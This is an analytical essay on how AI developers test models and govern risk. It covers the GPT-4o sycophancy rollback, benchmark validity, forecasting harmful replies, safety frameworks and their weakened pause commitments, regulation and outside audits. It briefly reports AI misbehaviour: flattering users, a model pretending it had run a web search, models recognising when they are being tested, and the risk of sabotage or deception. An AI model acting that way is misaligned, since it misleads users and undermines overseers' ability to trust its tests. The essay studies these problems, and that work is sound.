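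The testers' impression was hard to act on. Anyone can verify a broken leg, but "slightly off" identifies neither the problem nor its severity. OpenAI's accounts also omit how often testers had voiced similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Ignoring the doubts was understandable if testers raised them every time, but they were a serious warning if testers rarely did. A simple record of testers' doubts and later problems, like the one Meehl proposed for clinicians, would show how seriously to take them.

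### Whether OpenAI kept its new rules

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and user trials looked good. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

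There is public evidence that OpenAI has kept some of these promises. In August 2026, it published a separate safety document with test results for an update to GPT-5.6, a model already in ChatGPT, whereas it had not even announced the GPT-4o update in advance. The safety document for GPT-6 Astra describes a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so at least one kind of behavior test can now stop a model before employees use it. But the document presents this process as part of securing OpenAI's own development work against misuse and harmful actions by the model, which is a different concern from flattery.

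OpenAI now also tracks how often ChatGPT's replies encourage emotional reliance, one of the dangers it named in 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, reports that the rate rose from 12.6 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 32.1 with GPT-5.4. The researchers had forecast a rate of 10.6 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI was by then measuring the problem, but its forecasting method failed to predict the increase.

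The promise to let testers' doubts block a launch is the hardest to check. Outsiders usually don't hear about canceled launches, so they can read the rule without learning what happens when testers object despite good test scores.

### What safety tests measure

OpenAI lacked a test it needed for GPT-4o, but a developer can also have a test that doesn't measure what it is named for. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to look for such mismatches. Two benchmarks that both measure bias, for example, should rank models similarly. Benchmarks for bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content often failed this check, and some pairs produced unrelated or even opposite rankings.

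BBQ, a common bias test, may partly measure reasoning ability. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may reason badly. Models' rankings on BBQ's accuracy score resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. A developer could therefore raise its BBQ score by building a model that reasons better but is no less biased. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

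Desai and colleagues caution that good tests with the same label can give conflicting results, because "bias" or "safety" may refer to several different things. A high score then supports a claim only about the kind of bias or safety that the test covers.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 points between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a test, enough to reverse the ranking of some models. Error bars show only how much a score might change with other questions of the same type, so they do not include this uncertainty.

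An easy test format can also hide a dangerous improvement. Reed and colleagues describe how OpenAI gave its o3 model a virology test with one correct option per question. The model scored 59 percent, the same as o1, an earlier model. The test's makers recommended a harder version, in which models had to identify every correct option, but they published this advice only after OpenAI's report. On that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 35 percent.

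### From test results to behavior in use

Even a test that measures the right thing may not predict how a model will behave with real users. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4 percent of benchmark papers offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. In many of those papers, the evidence was an argument about the benchmark's design, and fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how models behave in use. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in some of which models with strong scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers.

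Williams and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how test results relate to behavior after release, because they compared forecasts made from tests with what ChatGPT later did. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed users' identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next reply. Another AI model counted how many of these replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as hateful content or deceiving the user. After the launch, the researchers repeated the count on real conversations with the new model. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

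Across nine kinds of prohibited content, the researchers compared replayed conversations with a common type of safety test. That test uses difficult prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of a problem had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92 percent), and the difficult prompts in seven (54 percent).

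The rate of replies in the category "violent wrongdoing" fell from 24.9 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 15.9 with GPT-5.4, which matched the forecast from the replayed conversations. On the difficult prompts, however, the share of unsafe answers rose from 2.1 to 2.9 percent, so a manager who saw only that result would have thought the new model was less safe.

The 54 percent figure slightly understates how well the difficult prompts performed, because three of their six failures were ties in which they drew no extremist answers from any of the models and so gave no forecast. These prompts are also meant to show how a model behaves under pressure in rare situations. They may do that well, but on this evidence a developer should not use them to forecast how often users will encounter a problem.

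Across all 20 categories, replaying conversations forecast GPT-5.4's rates no better than assuming that nothing would change, though it did better in eight of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially. Ohlin and Duncan had tested parole tables against a similar baseline, with similarly modest results. The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for replies in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real versions of ChatGPT, which they think they can reduce.

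OpenAI was also testing its own method on its own models. The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release and revised them afterward, though before looking at the results. It later corrected two mistakes, both of which had favored its method. The same AI grader judged the simulated and the real replies, so a fault in the grader could make the forecasts look accurate even if both counts of bad replies were wrong. The study begins to validate one way of predicting common misbehavior, but it did not track whether bad replies harmed the people who received them.

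Recent models also often classify their situation as a test, which makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of good behavior in use. GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9 percent of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.4 percent of real conversations.

Small tests can also miss rare harms. If a model gives no harmful reply to 520 prompts drawn at random from real use, the developer can be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 570 per 100,000. The rate of hateful replies from GPT-5.4 was far lower, at 39 per 100,000, and finding even one would probably take thousands of prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares clean results from small tests to early drug trials, which people treated as evidence of safety even though they were too small to reveal rare side effects. Disasters such as thalidomide led regulators to demand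 larger trials, planned in advance.

### Time, cost and fast-changing models

Developers have reasons to limit their tests. Reed and colleagues note that companies sometimes face significant time constraints before a launch. OpenAI published safety documents for GPT-5.4 Thinking on March 5, 2026, for GPT-5.5 seven weeks later, on April 23, and for GPT-5.6 11 weeks after that, on July 9. By the time a year-long study of one model was finished, most users would have moved to another. Test results can go out of date faster than the Illinois parole tables did.

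This is a good argument against very long studies, but it does not justify the lack of short ones. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's real behavior over two weeks and finished collecting data 21 days after its release. A developer that releases models often can check its forecasts often if it records them before each launch. OpenAI has moved in this direction by including tests on "representative prompts" alongside the difficult ones in the GPT-5.5 document.

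Developers also save time by assuming that similar models behave alike. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, the same model with more computing power for each answer, and tests Pro separately only where it expects a difference that matters. This is sensible if someone occasionally tests both versions in full to check the assumption. OpenAI's expectations can be wrong, as they were for the GPT-4o update, which it had expected to be fairly subtle.

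The cost of testing varies widely. Desai and colleagues used about 1,050 hours on a high-end AI chip for their whole study of 53 models. Even at $10 an hour, that would be $10,500, a trivial amount for a leading developer. Tests that require virologists, or that have models work for many hours on realistic tasks, cost much more, so a company can reasonably run fewer of them. But expense does not explain missing error bars, and a basic flattery test would have been cheap compared with withdrawing a ChatGPT update.

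OpenAI's broader defense is that evaluations "won't catch everything" and that real use reveals problems nobody predicted. This is true, and it supports releasing a model gradually and watching it closely. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI noticed the fault within days and reversed it. But users had already encountered it, and a company cannot undo harms such as an attack that a model helped someone carry out.

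Very rare failures are the hardest to find in testing. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10 percent). Yet if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, it would happen about 50 times a week.

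## Safety frameworks at the leading AI developers

OpenAI's managers had no rule for weighing the GPT-4o update's good scores against testers' doubts. Developers write safety frameworks, which tie test results to safeguards, to settle such questions in advance. Most frameworks cover only catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so they would not have caught the update's flattery.

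### From one framework to twelve

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's overview, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), lists 12 published frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

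Parole tables spread far more slowly than safety frameworks. Two decades after Illinois introduced its table, no other state had used one continuously. But a company can publish a framework and go on making decisions as before. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, name six companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework and had not done so: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework.

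All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for models in use. Eleven also cover the security of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), because a thief who copied them could run the model without safeguards. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and eight give conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

### One threshold, from test to safeguard

Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments, in which a company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force from May 2025 to February 2026, had a threshold called CBRN-3. A model reached this threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic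 then had to apply a set of safeguards called ASL-3.

Anthropic had to run a full round of tests when a model was much more capable than the last one it had fully tested, or after six months of improvements. Testers used versions without safety training, since an attacker might find a way around that training. They compared what a well-funded beginner could achieve in a year using the model with what the same person could achieve using the online resources of 2023. If the company could not show that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, it had to act as though the model had reached it.

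Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to show before releasing the model that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help from it with such weapons. It also had to protect the weights against criminals, terrorists and most other thieves, though not against governments that targeted the company specifically. If these safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could use equally strong temporary measures. Failing that, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security was in place.

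The rule about the burden of proof mattered because the tests were inconclusive. Claude Opus 4 was the first model to trigger ASL-3, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a forum post from May 2025. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that having to comply led it to develop better classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and that the standard as a whole had proved affordable. Some other companies have since added similar classifiers. Anthropic's account is good evidence that a framework changed what a company did, although it is self-reported and does not mention any launch that the policy delayed.

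Anthropic also changed its ASL-3 safeguards in the month it first needed them. From May 14, 2025, ASL-3 no longer required protecting model weights against employees with access to them. The company reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that attackers were more likely to get help with weapons by jailbreaking the public version. That may be right, but a company that can change the required safeguards just before they apply has made a weaker promise than the if-then form suggests.

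### How much the frameworks promise

Stelling and colleagues, at the risk-management organization SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework got 0 percent for a criterion it did not mention and 100 percent for a complete and exemplary treatment. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may").

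Anthropic came first with 34 percent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 24, Meta 21 and Google DeepMind 20. Cohere came last with 8, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on every criterion. That score was 54 percent, three times the median, and a company could reach it using only measures already in the twelve frameworks.

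| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks them | 20% | 75% | 55 points |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% | 33 points |
| Identification: finding possible dangers | 16% | 47% | 31 points |
| Analysis: how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it | 17% | 39% | 22 points |

The scores are low partly because the criteria draw on other industries, which had decades to develop their practices. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the criteria's main source, and SaferAI helped write the G42 framework, which came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose their work for G42 and published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores so readers can check them.

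More fundamentally, the scores measure only what companies wrote. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card. Another company may have careful procedures it has never published. Ratings that count other evidence rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, for example, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5 percent.

### An adoption gap and a knowledge gap

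The gap is widest in governance, and it looks like a gap in adoption, since companies could copy practices that already exist elsewhere. Banks, airlines and nuclear plants have long had risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, and some AI developers have equivalents. G42 has a management committee for AI risk. OpenAI has a safety advisory group and a board committee that can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. Anthropic has a "responsible scaling officer" who must approve important launches. Yet the median score was zero both for having an executive risk officer and for having a management risk committee, and seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audits of AI risk.

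One company's high score on a criterion does not prove that the practice would work everywhere. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues consider the leaders in capability. Such a company can make strong commitments if it does not expect to build a model dangerous enough to test them.

A hypothetical company that copied every developer's best ideas would still score only 39 percent on risk analysis. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Neither says how likely a catastrophe would have to be before the company stopped. No company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. To choose that rate well,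 a company would have to know what chance of disaster it implies, and nobody does. Stelling and colleagues therefore suggest that the methods may not exist yet, in which case the problem is a lack of knowledge.

Their inference is reasonable but not certain, because some of what looks like missing knowledge may be reluctance. The ceiling would be just as low if every company knew what to write and none wanted to. A developer could declare without any new science that it will accept at most a one-in-10,000 chance per year of causing a thousand deaths, though it would need new science to show that it is within that limit. Its lawyers might prefer that it not state one. Similarly, nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, although OpenAI had promised dedicated work on this in its first framework.

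The knowledge gap is clearest for the risk that people lose control of a model. The median score for safeguards against this risk was 6 percent, and the companies that addressed it mostly described research they hoped to do.

Even the highest-scoring practices are mostly endorsed rather than validated. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts about what AI developers should do, and many of the criteria include practices that respondents broadly supported. Clinicians also widely trusted their own judgment before anyone compared it with a formula.

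A developer without a risk officer is going against advice and the practice of other industries, though not against data. The delay is still hard to justify, because a risk officer and an internal audit cost little compared with training a model, and weak evidence is enough to justify a cheap precaution. A company has a better excuse for not publishing a numerical risk limit if it has no way to check whether it is meeting that limit.

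### How the promises change

Companies revise their frameworks, so a score can soon be out of date. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every available version and found seven developers with at least two. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who was responsible, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what would happen as a result.

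Companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75 percent) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The share of all commitments that came out of a revision weaker was lower, about four in ten by Zhu's counts, because many commitments did not change materially. Companies also added 173 commitments. If these additions count as material changes, slightly less than half of all changes weakened, removed or moved a commitment.

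Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn about each change from the company's own announcement or changelog. Companies had published some account of eight of the revisions, which contained 392 material changes. The accounts omitted 30 percent of these changes and described another 34 percent only in general terms, for example by saying that safeguard requirements had become less prescriptive. Zhu calls this combined 64 percent silent. The figure excludes xAI's four revisions because the company published no account of any of them.

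Google DeepMind set one threshold at "substantially accelerating" AI research and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In the next version, it dropped the example and referred only to "historical rates", though its announcement described the thresholds as sharper. Across all companies, 70 percent of the changes that weakened a framework were made silently, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened one.

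Weakening a commitment does not always make a safety policy worse. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval after which it had to retest a model from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. Zhu's figures show only whether the wording became stronger or weaker, so readers still have to judge whether each change was sensible.

The measurements have other weaknesses. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of coding, and Anthropic is one of the companies in the study. Zhu, who had designed the coding rules and already had a view about the answer, then settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 and agreed well with Zhu about which changes were material and about their direction. Their agreement with Zhu about whether companies had announced the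 changes fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions, although their overall rates were within a few points of Zhu's on the same sample.

The silent share also depends on the unit counted, falling from 64 to 49 percent when Zhu counted whole sections of a framework instead of single commitments. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so nobody can tell whether AI developers are unusually quiet about their revisions.

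Zhu considers two explanations for the silence. One is structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. Large organizations divide up work so finely that nobody sees all the small departures from the rules. The people who write a changelog may likewise remember the themes of a revision and overlook individual promises that changed. That would explain why companies described so many changes only in general terms.

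It would not explain why weakenings went unmentioned more often than strengthenings, but the other explanation, decoupling, would. In this view, an organization keeps up a formal structure to satisfy outsiders while its real work follows other rules, so it advertises what it adds and says little about what it loosens. The pattern held in seven of the eight revisions that came with an account of their changes. This favors decoupling, though there were only 54 strengthenings to compare, and both explanations could be true. Zhu does not accuse anyone of hiding changes, since the people who write changelogs may simply be proudest of what is new.

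### Anthropic's pause commitment

The best-known revision came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic replaced a commitment from its first framework. The company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists the measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do separately from those it thinks the whole industry should take. The industry-wide measures are stricter, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model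 can show that catastrophic risk is contained, in which case Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

In return, the company committed to publishing a list of safety goals and publicly grading itself against them, and to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead mainly by pointing to risks that other companies' models already pose, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

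The old promise also had an exception. A footnote in the 2025 version said that if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, because its models would then add little to the danger. It would also acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. Anthropic previously had to stop by default, but under the revision it has to stop only if its competitors are far behind or careful.

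Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its tests had not shown whether its models were dangerous. The models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had moved slowly, and the political mood in Washington favored growth and competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. The RAND research organization had concluded that security good enough to stop the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

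Uncertainty about tests is a weak reason for dropping a commitment to pause, because the old policy already dealt with it by treating a model as dangerous when the tests were inconclusive. The uncertainty mainly affected how others responded. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade rivals and governments to act too, but the evidence was ambiguous and persuaded few of them. The argument about security is stronger. If a company promises to pause until it meets a security standard it cannot reach, it has in effect promised to pause permanently, and it is better to admit in advance that it won't do that.

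Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. He told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. He also told *Time* that he saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Some critics accepted much of this but objected to how Anthropic had handled its promises. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that hardly anyone wanted Anthropic to carry out a senseless pause just because it had promised one. But he argued that a company must still answer for breaking its promises, and for making promises that it was always going to break. A post defending the change, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concedes that Anthropic was responsible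 for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably. One reader replied that employees had told them exactly that more than a dozen times.

Chris Painter, a director of METR, liked the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure*. Without a fixed limit, a company can justify each small step and end up doing something it would once have refused to do.

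The critics have the stronger argument about trust. A commitment to pause is valuable because others can rely on it when it becomes hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that happened. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals went ahead, had not yet arisen. It did explain the revision at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with the unexplained changes at other companies. But Zhu found 86 material changes in the revision, and the announcement left out 27 of them, including the end of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

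Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* four more times. In April it added that it might also pause in other situations, and the version dated July 8, 2026 says that the company "would strongly consider" doing so. That is a statement of intention, and outsiders could not easily show that Anthropic had broken it.

### Why no developer wants to wait alone

To illustrate Anthropic's argument about competition, suppose two developers each have a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, and each needs three months to add safeguards. An attacker needs only one unguarded model, so the danger falls only if both companies wait. Each company values that reduction at $500 million. Each loses $200 million in delayed sales if both wait, but a company that waits alone loses $1 billion in sales to the other.

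The table shows how one developer fares, compared with what happens if both launch immediately.

| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer waits** | Gains $300 million | Loses $1 billion |
| **Developer launches** | Gains $1 billion | No change |

The developer does better by launching whether its rival waits or launches, and the rival faces the same choice. Both therefore launch, although each would have been $300 million better off if both had waited. This happens even though both companies in the example put a high value on safety.

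A developer that delays a model bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone shares the benefit, and there is no benefit if a rival launches anyway. Lenders did not face this problem when they considered credit scoring, because a lender that adopted a scorecard kept the benefit whatever its rivals did.

A promise to wait if the other company waits would solve the problem in the example, because each developer would then choose between both waiting and both launching. Anthropic's new commitments follow this logic, but they require strong evidence about every competitor with a comparable model, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information. One company that publishes no framework could leave that requirement unmet.

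The argument is also stronger for misuse, where an attacker can switch to whichever model has the weakest safeguards, than for accidents or sabotage by a company's own models. If two companies each run a model with a 2 percent chance of causing a disaster by itself, one company can cut the total risk from about 4 percent to 2 percent by stopping, even if the other continues. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this difference. The company expects to keep meeting its industry-wide standard on sabotage by current kinds of models, but says it cannot guarantee the safety of models that automate most AI research.

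Anthropic adds that if a careful company falls behind, it can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence the industry. That may be true, but any developer that considers itself more responsible than its rivals can use the same argument, and probably most do.

Several frameworks now take competition into account. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible, so a rival's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below the threshold. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks also let them consider competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues point out that when companies measure themselves against each other, one company's lower standard gives the rest a reason to lower theirs. The Frontier Model Forum responds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage. Both points are right, which is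 why the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested, according to Semafor, that no company can slow down without regulation.

### What California and the European Union require

Governments have started to regulate safety frameworks, so far mostly by requiring companies to write and follow them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must also cover models they use only internally, and it must describe how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk and judges whether a model has reached them. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework,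 although it is not yet clear what would count as a violation.

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing and following a Code of Practice. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They must also review their safety framework at least once a year and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed.

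The Code's requirement for measurable levels goes further than most companies had gone voluntarily. Eight of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues read scored 10 percent or less on numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The Code may therefore lead more companies to adopt measurable levels, but where nobody knows which measurement tracks the danger, a company can comply by choosing a largely meaningless number.

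Neither set of rules resolves the conflict between safety and competition, because both let each company decide how dangerous a model must be before the company stops. A developer that sets a strict limit can still lose customers to one that does not. A fine of $1 million would do little to deter a company that stood to lose $1 billion by waiting. SB 53 also punishes companies for breaking their own promises, which gives them a reason to promise less, or to write "may" instead of "will".

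The rules on revisions also let a company justify a new version in general terms without listing the promises it changed. Zhu found that 60 percent of material changes were unannounced in the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect, and 67 percent in the five completed afterward. These are too few revisions to show what effect the law had. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment.

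A developer that revises its safety framework can make the changes much easier to follow, with little effort, by publishing a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic published one for its April 2026 revision. It showed all five material changes, two of which were unclear in the accompanying written summaries. Anthropic did not publish one for the February revision that replaced its pause commitment.

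## Outside assessment of AI developers

When a company publishes a marked-up safety framework, readers can see which promises it has changed, but they have to trust it to keep the others. Outside assessment reduces the need for trust because a body the company does not control examines its models or practices.

### Who gets access, who pays and who publishes

Most outsiders who test AI models have the same access as any customer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveys the rarer cases in which developers gave more access, and proposes full audits like those accountants perform. The table compares the main forms of outside assessment.

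| Form | What assessors can examine | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Models before release, sometimes with internal documents | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreement with the developer |
| Contracted evaluators | Usually a model's answers, sometimes a version without safeguards | Donors and developers | Depends on a contract, which is usually confidential |
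| Public graders | Published documents and any survey answers companies volunteer | The grader | The grader |
| Full audits (proposed) | Models, records, staff and use of computing power | No agreed answer yet | The board gets the full report and the public gets a summary |

The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less. Most contracted evaluators are small, specialized nonprofits. Apollo Research, for example, has 15 to 20 staff and tests models mainly for deception, while SecureBio assesses biological risks. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people do this kind of work full time.

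A developer usually negotiates a separate contract with each evaluator, so it has a large say in what the evaluator tests, when it tests, and what it publishes. Google DeepMind often mentions outside testers without naming them. An evaluator also needs the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, which gives it a reason to soften criticism even if nobody asks it to. In December 2025, several evaluators founded the AI Evaluator Forum. Its first standard requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest and prohibits pay that depends on their findings.

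### Tests of models in 2025 and 2026

According to Brundage and colleagues, outside testers rarely saw a model more than a few weeks before launch and often had only days. Even in some of the closest collaborations, which involved METR and Apollo Research, developers offered little beyond remote access to the model, some of its written reasoning, a version that does not refuse harmful requests, a few internal documents, private assurances and one staff interview.

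Developers sometimes changed a model partway through an outside test. When their computers were overloaded, they sometimes swapped in a weaker version without telling the testers. They also often declined to promise not to train on the test questions, and training on them could make the same test unreliable for later models.

Some evaluators did more than run tests. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. It also read the unredacted version of a safety document so that it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. When assessing GPT-5.1 Codex-Max, METR used private information about OpenAI's plans to estimate how capable the company's later models would be. Outside reviewers criticized drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, although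 each had an interest in its rival's results.

OpenAI and Anthropic had continuing relationships with outside testers, while Meta, Mistral and xAI used them less consistently. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside tests of Chinese models before release. The gap among American developers narrowed in May 2026, when CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

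Brundage and colleagues report that some of these tests, run by the British and American institutes, found safety problems that developers fixed before release. This is good evidence that outsiders can find faults that a developer has missed. But their paper gives no example of an outside result that postponed a launch, which is a bigger step than fixing a fault. No one has measured whether models that outsiders test cause less harm, so the practice as a whole has been endorsed but not yet validated.

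The US government delayed public access to some models in 2026. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because officials wanted time to assess its capabilities, then released it to the public on July 9. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The OpenAI restriction allowed time for testing, but it does not show that a bad test result would have stopped the launch.

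### Grades from public documents

Outsiders can grade a company from published material without its permission. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It drew on public documents and companies' answers to a survey, which it organized under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven volunteer experts then graded the companies in each area from A to F, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

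The table includes scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). "Existential safety" covers companies' plans for preventing a catastrophe from much more capable AI.

| Company | Grade, July 2026 | Score | Score, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 | C+ | D+ |
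| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 | C+ | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 | F | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | – | F | F |

Small changes in these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ to C because its score dropped by 0.03, about a tenth of the distance between those grades. The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. It also added two indicators between the editions. The gap of 0.69 points between Google DeepMind and Meta is much harder to attribute to chance.

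Graders can see from documents when a company has dropped a promise. The index records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or voided pledges to pause. It also recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the company's safety advisory group, a weakness visible in its published rules.

But documents do not show whether staff follow the rules, how well a company protects its model weights, or which models it uses only internally. As with SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks, a careful company that publishes nothing will look much like a careless one. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do not certify how safely individual models perform. At least two of the seven reviewers, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, sharply criticize the industry in statements published with the index.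 A different panel might have given higher grades, though perhaps in a similar order.

The institute hopes that low grades will embarrass companies into improving. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, which fits that hope. But Meta also faced approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe, and these may have mattered more.

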